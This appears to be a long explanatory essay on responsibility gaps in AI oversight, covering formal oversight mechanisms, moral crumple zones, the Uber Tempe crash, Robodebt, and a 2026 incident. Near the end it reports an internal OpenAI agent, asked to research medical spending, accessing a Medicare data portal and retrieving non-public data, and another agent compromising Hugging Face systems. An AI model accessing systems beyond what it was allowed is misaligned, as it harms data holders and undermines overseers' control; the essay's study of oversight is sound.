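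The factories act in numerical order. Six of the eight possible paths end with dead fish. In two of the six, the first two factories left a lake free that factory 3 could have used, so factory 3 is responsible. In the other four, nobody is responsible. Factory 3 could not prevent the deaths because factory 2 had already made them unavoidable. Factory 2 could have made a better choice, but factory 3 might still have killed the fish.

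Mohsen and Naumov then put two of the factories under the same company. The gap remains if the company runs factories 1 and 2. If it runs factories 2 and 3, it can wait for factory 1 to choose a lake and then use the other two. This means it can always save the fish, and it is responsible whenever they die. Merging two decisions closes the gap here only when it gives one company the power to guarantee a safe outcome.

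Some harms may call for more than one responsible agent. A mechanism has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome, so one-oversight means that there is no gap. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate two-oversight by adding three more factories with the same choice of lakes as the first three, and raising the limit so that the fish in a lake die only if all four factories that can use it do so. One AI agent controls the first three factories to act and another controls the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake, and the other can then add at most two more to any lake, which leaves every lake at least one load short of the fatal four. Both agents could therefore have prevented any deaths. Neither can guarantee that the fish die, so there is no dictator at the start. There may be nobody responsible if the fish survive, but the definition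 only requires responsibility for harmful outcomes.

In the example, the company that owns all six factories starts with a single agent, which gives only one-oversight. It then replaces that agent with three agents that control two factories each. This gives two-oversight, but two agents would be enough. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some assignment of the decisions achieves k-oversight, an assignment to just k agents can achieve it too.

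The proof gives every point in the process a number, which can be thought of as the number of wrong choices separating it from harm. Harmful outcomes get 0 and safe ones get infinity. The number falls by at most one per step, and every decision has at least one option that does not lower it. Agent 1 makes all the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 makes those at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at k or higher, it can reach 0 only if each of the k agents at some point chooses an option that lowers the number. Any one of them could therefore have prevented the harm by never choosing such an option.

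The same numbers provide a test of whether k-oversight is possible:

1. Give 0 to the harmful outcomes and to every point from which harm is already unavoidable.
2. Give 1 to every remaining point from which a single step can lead to a 0, and to any point from which the process is bound to reach a point that already has a number.
3. Continue in the same way with 2, 3 and so on. Points that never get a number this way count as infinity.

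If the starting point's number is at least k, then k-oversight is possible, and the numbers can be used to decide who should control what. If the number is lower, no reassignment will achieve it. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the graph grows.

For the lender, the test gives the starting point a 1 under the two-objection rule, because the reviewer's confirmation is enough to make the refusal final. Giving both decisions to one person would close the gap, but no reassignment could make two people responsible. Under the one-objection rule, the starting point gets a 2.

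But the graph can be enormous. A process with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion possible paths. Jiang and Naumov study mechanisms written compactly as logical formulas, and prove that checking these for gaps is "Π₃-complete". Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for such problems to exist. Surprisingly, checking that a mechanism has neither gaps nor diffusion is easier than checking for gaps alone. This difficulty does not matter for a reviewer and a manager, whose process is small enough to check by hand, but it could matter for a large network of AI agents.

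Two-oversight is also an awkward goal, because it guarantees that at least two agents share responsibility for every harm. Naumov's other papers describe such sharing as undesirable, since each agent can blame the others or wait for them to act. Mohsen and Naumov are concerned with unreliable AI agents. With two-oversight, one well-behaved agent can prevent the harm even if the other goes rogue, and protection against k colluding agents requires (k+1)-oversight. That is a good reason to give several agents the power to prevent a harm, but the mathematics cannot establish whether they will use it when they know that others can too.

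### What the definition leaves out

Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry behind him, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on, while the lorry driver is not responsible because braking would have been useless by then. The definition takes no account of duties, and most people would probably say the opposite, since the uncle was trying to obey the law and a lorry driver has a duty to keep a safe distance.

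Who is responsible also depends on when the tree begins. If it began a minute earlier, with the lorry driver choosing how closely to follow, the driver would be responsible too. In the lender's case, nobody is responsible under the two-objection rule if the tree begins when the file reaches the reviewer. But if it begins last spring, it includes the risk committee's chance to keep the threshold at 600 points. The electrician's 612 would then have passed without any review, so the committee is counterfactually responsible for the refusal. Anyone assessing a chain of approval should check whether the tree leaves out earlier decision-makers before concluding that there is a gap.

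The committee would reply that it had never heard of the electrician. Naumov accepts that knowledge matters, and requires that responsible agents know which action would prevent the outcome. In 2017, two candidates tied for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England and drew straws for it. The loser could have won by drawing the other straw, but it would be absurd to hold the loser responsible for losing without knowing which straw would win.

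Under this requirement, the committee is no longer responsible, but the gap under the one-objection rule reopens. The reviewer and the manager both knew that an objection would produce a loan, but neither knew that this applicant would repay it. If the harm is a wrong decision, and not just a refusal, they had the power to prevent it but did not know how. Naumov suggests hiding information from some agents to control diffusion, since people who don't know how to prevent an outcome are not responsible for it. That may be harmless in the software of self-driving cars, but in a company it would reward managers for not finding out how to prevent wrong decisions.

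The model doesn't account for fear of superiors. It treats a reviewer who would lose a bonus for objecting too often as just as able to object as one whose manager welcomes objections. Naumov lists limits on the cost of preventing harm among the matters the field still has to consider. Braham and van Hees's theory is closer to the ordinary idea of responsibility, because it concerns whether one could reasonably demand that the person act otherwise.

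The definition doesn't account for probability either. Suppose the lender uses the two-objection rule and the manager has accepted 95 of the reviewer's last 100 objections. If the reviewer confirms the refusal, the reviewer is not responsible under the definition, because an objection would almost certainly have secured the loan but was not guaranteed to. Or suppose the reviewer objects but leaves out the bank statements that support the application, and the manager, seeing little reason to grant the loan, confirms the refusal. The reviewer is again not responsible, because the omission made the harm likely but not certain.

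### Other ways to be responsible

The main alternative is responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens. In the simplest version, an agent sees to a harm by taking the step that removes the last chance of avoiding it. A reviewer who confirms a refusal under the two-objection rule does this, and so does factory 2 when it leaves factory 3 no safe lake. If the harm was avoidable at the start, exactly one agent must have taken that step, so there is no gap in responsibility.

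Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, considers this version too crude. A doctor who ignores a dying patient for six days and then gives a treatment that is sure to work has taken the decisive step, but hardly deserves praise for ensuring the cure, since the patient could have died on any of those days. Shi adds the condition that the agent could guarantee the result from the start and kept that power throughout. The lender's reviewer meets this condition under the two-objection rule, because the reviewer could guarantee a refusal all along. Shi proves that no process with two agents has a gap if agents can be responsible in either this sense or the counterfactual one.

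A responsibility gap can return when there are three agents. Shi's example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. By 2014 there were serious doubts about the conviction. The governor favoured clemency, the state's parole board was set to deny it, and a bill in the legislature would have let the governor decide alone. Had the legislature rejected the bill and the board denied the petition, nobody would have been responsible in either sense for keeping Beach in prison. The board could not have guaranteed that result from the start, because the legislature might have taken away its veto. In fact, the Montana House approved the bill, and the governor granted clemency in November 2015.

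Neither notion covers the reviewer who left out the bank statements. "Best-effort" responsibility might, because it applies to anyone who did not take the action that would have done most to prevent the harm. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate it with three people who all vote, by secret ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved the cat alone and no single vote made its death certain, but each could have voted to spare it. Mohsen and Naumov think this notion makes sense only if everyone acts once and at the same time, because in a longer sequence the best first move may depend on what others do later. Responsibility could instead fall on anyone who failed to minimise the expected chance of harm. That describes the reviewer's fault well, but somebody would have to estimate the chances.

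A different response is to accept that nobody is responsible for the harm and ask who is responsible for this gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. If a conference never reviews a paper because the assigned reviewer forgot, that reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, no one is responsible for the missing review, but the chair of the programme committee is responsible for the gap. If the chair falls ill and has no replacement, there can be a gap at this level too, and one can look for third-order responsibility. They prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable at the start, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than n.

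The lender's reviewer is second-order responsible for the refusal under the two-objection rule, because an objection would have led either to a loan or to a manager who was responsible for denying it. The executives who chose that rule are also second-order responsible, because under the one-objection rule somebody would have been responsible for any refusal. Second-order responsibility is a weaker charge than causing the refusal, but it applies to people who are not responsible under the other notions. Shi observes that those who assign tasks or set the rules are often responsible for the lack of a responsible person.

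### Designing an approval chain

Designers of an approval chain should start with the mistake they most want to prevent, and let each overseer stop it alone. If an AI system refuses applicants by default and wrongful refusals are the main worry, one objection should be enough to overturn a refusal. If the system can move money or launch something dangerous, two people should have to approve. Extra approvers can make things worse. If overturning a refusal takes three objections in a row, the refusal can become final at either of the first two reviewers with nobody counterfactually responsible, meaning that no one person's different choice would have changed the outcome. Only the third reviewer can ever be responsible in that sense.

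Wrongly granting a loan and wrongly refusing one both hurt people. A lender with only a reviewer and a manager can avoid gaps in responsibility for both mistakes only by letting one of them decide every file alone. With more staff, it can send each file to one named person who has full power to grant or refuse the loan. This is a form of dictatorship, though many offices would call the person a case owner. A lone underwriter can favour friends, however, and states created clemency boards to guard against similar abuses by corrupt or partial governors. The lender could have someone else examine the underwriter's decisions afterwards and demand reasons for them. That person would have no veto, so the underwriter would still make the decision.

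The case owner also needs enough information and time to use the power well, or the design will only appear to work. Naumov discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Its autopilot could hand control to the human driver, and Naumov counts both as responsible for her death. In Naumov's redesign, only the driver could decide when to take over, and the driver alone would be responsible for a crash after doing so. This removes the diffusion of responsibility, but in the model a driver with one second to brake has the same power as a driver with ten.

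## Overseers who are blamed for what they could not control

People who investigate a crash or a wrong decision often start with whoever was closest to the controls. That person may well have made a mistake, but they may also have had little power over the machine. Once they have taken the blame, people with more power may never have to explain themselves. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, though, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

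### How operators end up with the blame

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania thought there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Over a third of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators helped to cause the accident and made it worse, but objects to stopping the explanation there.

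The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how rules can encourage blaming overseers for what they could not control. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing with them. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

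Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands too quickly, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points to several differences from cases where operators were blamed. The story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could see a problem but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The Therac-25 also failed to do what its designers intended. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. The lender's reviewer would still be vulnerable to blame, because they could have objected and the model worked as its makers intended.

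### When blame is fair

Causal power and knowledge matter for blame as well as for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are morally responsible if they have both, along with control over their own actions. So an organisation that gives overseers too little power or information to prevent a harm has no grounds for blaming them for it.

Under a literal reading of the definition, an overseer who never looks at the screen isn't responsible, because they lack knowledge. It makes more sense to ask what the overseer could have found out by doing the job properly. Self-control is harder to judge, because Sterz and colleagues do not say how dull the work has to be before an overseer no longer has it. Both problems come up in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

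### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was on its second lap of a route in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed most of what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

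- About 6 seconds before the impact, the driver looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It reset its tracking each time, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, and so did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
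- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken more braking than Uber's specifications allowed, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.
- At about 1 second, the driver looked up.
- At about 0.2 seconds, the car alerted her that it was slowing down.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

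The driver told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's screen and had not used either of her phones until she called 911. Phone records later showed that she had been streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

She could therefore have seen Herzberg and acted, which makes her a poor example of someone blamed for what they could not control. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This tendency gives companies good reason to expect distracted drivers and guard against them, but it is much weaker evidence that this driver could not have put her phone away.

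Other people besides the safety driver could have made the crash less likely. The NTSB mostly attributes decisions to Uber's self-driving unit as a whole, so the distinction here between engineers and managers is approximate.

| Group | Controlled | Knew or could have found out | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The steering and brakes, and where she looked | That someone was crossing the road | Indictment for negligent homicide in 2020; guilty plea to endangerment and three years' supervised probation in 2023 |
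| Engineers | How the software classified people and when it could brake | That an experimental system would make mistakes | No criminal charges |
| Managers | The number of drivers in each car, checks on their attention, and safety staff and procedures | Whether drivers were watching the road, since a camera in the car filmed them | No criminal charges |

Uber's developers had limited emergency braking because it behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Streetsblog reports that Uber considered the Volvo's braking incompatible with its own system and admitted underestimating the difficulty of the drivers' job. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit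 had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. It could check videos of its drivers, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

Managers had months to make those changes, far longer than the seconds the driver had to act. But a second driver might also have missed Herzberg, so adding one would not have guaranteed her safety. The driver therefore meets the formal test of counterfactual responsibility more easily than managers who only made the crash more likely. Managers could have cancelled the tests, which would have guaranteed that no Uber car hit her, but they did not know that this particular crash was coming.

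In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, so no civil court examined its conduct in their case. The NTSB examined Uber more thoroughly than any other body. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own crossing as contributing factors. But the NTSB does not assign blame and could only make recommendations, and the law bars parties to a civil claim for damages from using its reports as evidence. The driver was the only person a criminal court sentenced. I would not call her a scapegoat in the ordinary sense, since she was at fault.

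 The case still fits Elish's argument in part, because the blame stopped with her.

### An overseer with one option

Software can also leave an overseer nominally in charge while removing most of the choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others.

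In the tenth flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for it. Those with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Those with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Yet they had made better and faster decisions in the first nine flights. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that participants who felt less responsible held the developer more responsible instead. According to the abstract, ratings of the system's responsibility did not change either, but the results section includes a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

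The gain in accuracy came largely from the experiment's design. In the first nine flights, the simulated AI always left the correct action available, so participants given only one option were right whenever they accepted it. A real system would sometimes remove the correct action. Participants with one option could still reject it, but across all groups, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

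Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In the last flight, however, people with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, even though no action on the screen could have saved the drone. They may have believed that another choice would have worked. If so, an employer could make overseers feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing, a danger Faas and colleagues also recognise.

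The participants were not experienced overseers, no real drone was at risk, and they did not rate the company that put the drone into service. Most importantly, the experiment measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much blame they deserved or would have received from others.

### Blaming the AI or the person beside it

In 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre got a place in an early round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used this and similar incidents to test whether people blame an AI more, and others less, if the AI seems to have a mind.

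In the first of three studies, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they gave the AI about 8 per cent and the programmer about 40. People who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. In the second study, 163 participants instead rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog, blamed the AI more than those who read a plain description, but did not blame anyone else less.

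The third study again asked participants to divide blame by percentage. Among 101 participants, a human-like description raised the AI's share from about 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from 29 to 23. The AI's share was still the smallest, even when it had a name and hobbies. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, in one-tailed tests. The company's blame thus fell only when the shares had to total 100 per cent, so extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. Joo calls this partial support for the idea of an AI scapegoat, which seems about right.

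People may hold a human more responsible for a team's error when the other member is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague, or read about an employee who did so. They then learned that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, and divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The human's share was roughly 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one, even when participants were judging themselves. In one experiment, participants who had imagined making loans too large for borrowers to repay gave themselves an average of 59 points with an AI partner and 48 with a colleague.

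Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. These results suggest that the lender's reviewer would get more blame when working with a model than when working with another clerk. But the scale included only the two team members, so participants could not blame the bank for the workflow or a supplier for the model, which is the choice that matters for a moral crumple zone.

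By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports new research in which human staff were more likely to blame AI "employees" for workplace mistakes. Whether people blame the AI or the person working with it probably depends on how the organisation presents the AI's role and which options the question gives them.

### Explaining somebody else's decision

Even when nobody blames them, workers may have to defend decisions they did not make. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems. The six in healthcare made the final decisions themselves. The five in management, who included restaurant crew as well as managers, were expected to follow their systems' recommendations or schedules. Only the five in finance had to explain an AI system's decisions to customers.

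When the system refused customers a loan, one banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two people in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only apologize to the other. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse loans without accounting for the cause of a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The software gave the managers few ways to record the cause or change the result.

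Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". The workers answered for decisions the system had made, often without knowing the reasons. They wanted explanations they could pass on, including what a customer could change to get a different result. The lender's reviewer could not have given the electrician such an explanation.

Disagreeing with the system can also be risky. A recruiting director in the management group said that colleagues usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. If only the person who disagrees has to give reasons, agreeing is the safer choice, even for someone with full authority to object.

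Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Each kind of AI role also came mainly from one industry, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effects of the role from those of banking or medicine. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged. A customer may therefore mistake a worker's best guess for the system's actual reason.

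### Naming one owner

One proposal is to name a single accountable owner for each AI system. The electrician would then know whom to question, and a regulator could ask for an explanation without first working out who did what. The owner would also have a reason to ask awkward questions early, such as how the model treats self-employed borrowers.

US aviation regulations have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and given that pilot final authority over it. Yet the computer could overrule the pilot in the normal mode of the Airbus that Air France flew. Elish argues that control has spread to designers and software while responsibility has stayed with the pilots. A company could separate responsibility from control in the same way by naming a junior product manager as the owner of a model that only the risk committee can suspend.

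Even a senior owner can become a scapegoat. Thompson's warning about leaders who publicly take responsibility applies here, because a named owner's resignation could end the search for others at fault. Fear of blame can also distort the owner's decisions. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but note that people who have to justify each override may let a bad output stand.

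An owner needs enough authority, information and time to make the title more than a label. What counts as enough depends on the system.

| The owner needs | At the lender | In Uber's test programme |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | To suspend the model, reopen a refusal, change the reviewers' workload and demand answers from the supplier | To stop the tests, keep two people in each car and refuse a software release |
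| Information | The gaps in the training data, refusals by occupation, objections and complaints | Known software faults, disabled safety features, near misses and recordings of inattentive drivers |
| Time | Enough to investigate complaints and test changes before they take effect | Enough to review recordings and approve staffing changes before a car goes out |

The owner of Uber's programme could not have taken the wheel, and the owner of the lender's system could not read every file. Their job would be to make sure the people who do those things have a fair chance of succeeding. An owner responsible for forty systems probably could not do that for any of them, even if it were part of the job description.

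Separating the duty to explain from blame also helps. The owner should have to explain any serious failure of the system, including one that began with the supplier, but deserves blame only for what they could reasonably have known about and changed. If the owner asks for a second driver and an executive refuses, the executive should have to justify the refusal, which is possible only if someone can later establish that the owner asked.

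## Two failures traced through the chain of command

Two failures involving the agency that pays Australia's welfare benefits left unusually full paper trails. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency, then called the Department of Human Services, used an automated system to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. In June 2026, after it had become Services Australia, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI got into one of its Medicare data portals, and the government didn't hear about it until September. In both cases, some people knew about the problem well before anyone told the public.

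### How income averaging created debts

The earlier scheme is usually called Robodebt. It used no machine learning. The software compared two sets of records and did a division.

Welfare recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount they reported. The tax office held the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. If the two records didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the department's software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the averages as the person's actual earnings.

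In an invented example with simplified rules, a student can receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (all amounts here are in Australian dollars). The student works for half the year, earns $1,200 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other half, the student has no work, correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit. The employer records $15,600 in earnings for the year.

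| | What happened | What averaging produces |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $15,600 ÷ 26 = $600 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($600 − $100) × 0.5 = $250 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $250 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | 13 × $250 = $3,250 |

Averaging is reliable for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The department used it on people receiving benefits, for whom it was least reliable because many have casual or seasonal jobs.

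The department had averaged incomes before, but its staff had also investigated mismatches, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The department went from starting about 20,000 of these reviews a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak. To catch wrong debts, a reviewer would have needed the fortnightly earnings, which the department had stopped collecting. Checking the software's sums would not have helped, because they were right.

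In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement between the government and the scheme's victims. According to his judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Two mothers later told a Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

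### The legal advice

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses and documents. Its July 2023 report shows that government lawyers had seen the main problem before the scheme began.

The Department of Human Services made the payments, but the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation, which tied each payment to the income for that fortnight. In a February 2015 briefing, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention income averaging and indicated that no new law was necessary.

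The warning reached a minister but was left out of the one document his colleagues would use to make the decision. Cabinet approved a plan that promised savings of more than $1 billion, without knowing how the department would calculate the debts or that government lawyers doubted it could calculate them that way.

### Warnings from below and outside

Staff and tribunals gave more warnings once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, could see from individual files that the department was raising debts people did not owe. In early 2017 Taylor bypassed several layers of management and wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell. Campbell's office passed the complaint to the people it was about, the managers responsible for the scheme, and they did not change the scheme.

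The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn individual welfare decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that the department could not prove a debt by averaging alone. He made five such rulings that year, and the department appealed none of them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped one person and left the scheme unchanged. An appeal might have produced a public judgment that the department would have had to follow in every case. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful.

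The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt in early 2017. The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended improvements but did not call the scheme unlawful. A former deputy secretary at Social Services told the Commission that she had realised averaging was in use and knew the legal problem, but lacked the courage to speak up.

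In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise it. A draft is easier to ignore than a final advice, because officials can say the question is still open. The question stayed open until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that the debts had no legal basis. In November, almost five years after the first advice, the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone and conceded in a case brought by another recipient, Deanna Amato, that her debt was invalid.

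### Who answered for Robodebt

The Commission found that Campbell had known the Cabinet proposal was misleading and had stayed silent. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings. The Commission used a sealed chapter to name the people it was referring for possible civil or criminal action.

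In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the civil service's code of conduct, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times between them. It attributed 12 of the breaches to Campbell and 13 to Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services in 2017. It found that Leon had misrepresented legal advice and delayed advice to the minister, among other breaches. Leon disputed the findings. Both women had left the service, so it could no longer demote or fine them.

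The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate any of them. The agency's inspector then found that its head had a conflict of interest and had stayed too involved in the decision. In February 2025 the agency reversed the decision and began investigating all six.

Taxpayers have borne most of the financial consequences. The 2021 settlement included $112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Even before that agreement, the scheme had cost about $565 million more than it saved, by the Royal Commission's figures.

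This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with questioning, judgement and some consequences, but it came late. It also reached people higher in the chain of command than it did after the Uber crash in Tempe. The Royal Commission could name senior people largely because officials had kept the advice, the briefing to the minister and the emails. Those records existed throughout the scheme but did not stop it, because nobody outside the two departments could demand to see them or knew what to ask for.

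### The Medicare portal breach

The OpenAI agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. On the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. Accounts that give the date as 18 June appear to be using American time.

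The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "minor", though he called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI maintains that the agent did not reach any individual's records. No independent party had confirmed this by early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects reporting by the Guardian and others. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by then.

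In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what. The July date below comes from the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*. The dates for the Australian Signals Directorate and for the agency's first contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting.

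| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew about the breach by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that an agent compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and later reviews its agents' earlier activity | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare incident | OpenAI's security team |
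| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | No one new, since nobody reads it that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The agency's security chief tells other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability" | Technology executives, in outline |
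| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence | The Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | |
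| 24 September | Albanese criticises the breach and the delay in public | The public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | |

News of the breach took 92 days to get from the portal to the Prime Minister's office. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI had not documented the breach. For the next 29, its security team knew but had not told Australia, and for the last nine, the message was inside the Australian government. These three delays are different problems, though the complaint that the government found out too late covers them all.

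### Fifty-four days without detection

OpenAI found the breach by going back through billions of past training and evaluation runs, so it already had records of what its agents had done. Nobody had looked at the relevant ones, and it is hard to say when anybody would have without the trouble at Hugging Face. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the email.

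Going back through old records is also expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A log that nobody reads until something else goes wrong can support an investigation, but it gives an overseer no chance to step in.

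### Twenty-nine days at OpenAI

Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited to speak to those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts." Investigators often have good reason to wait, because a premature warning can be wrong, and a company that retracts one will find it harder to get attention the next time.

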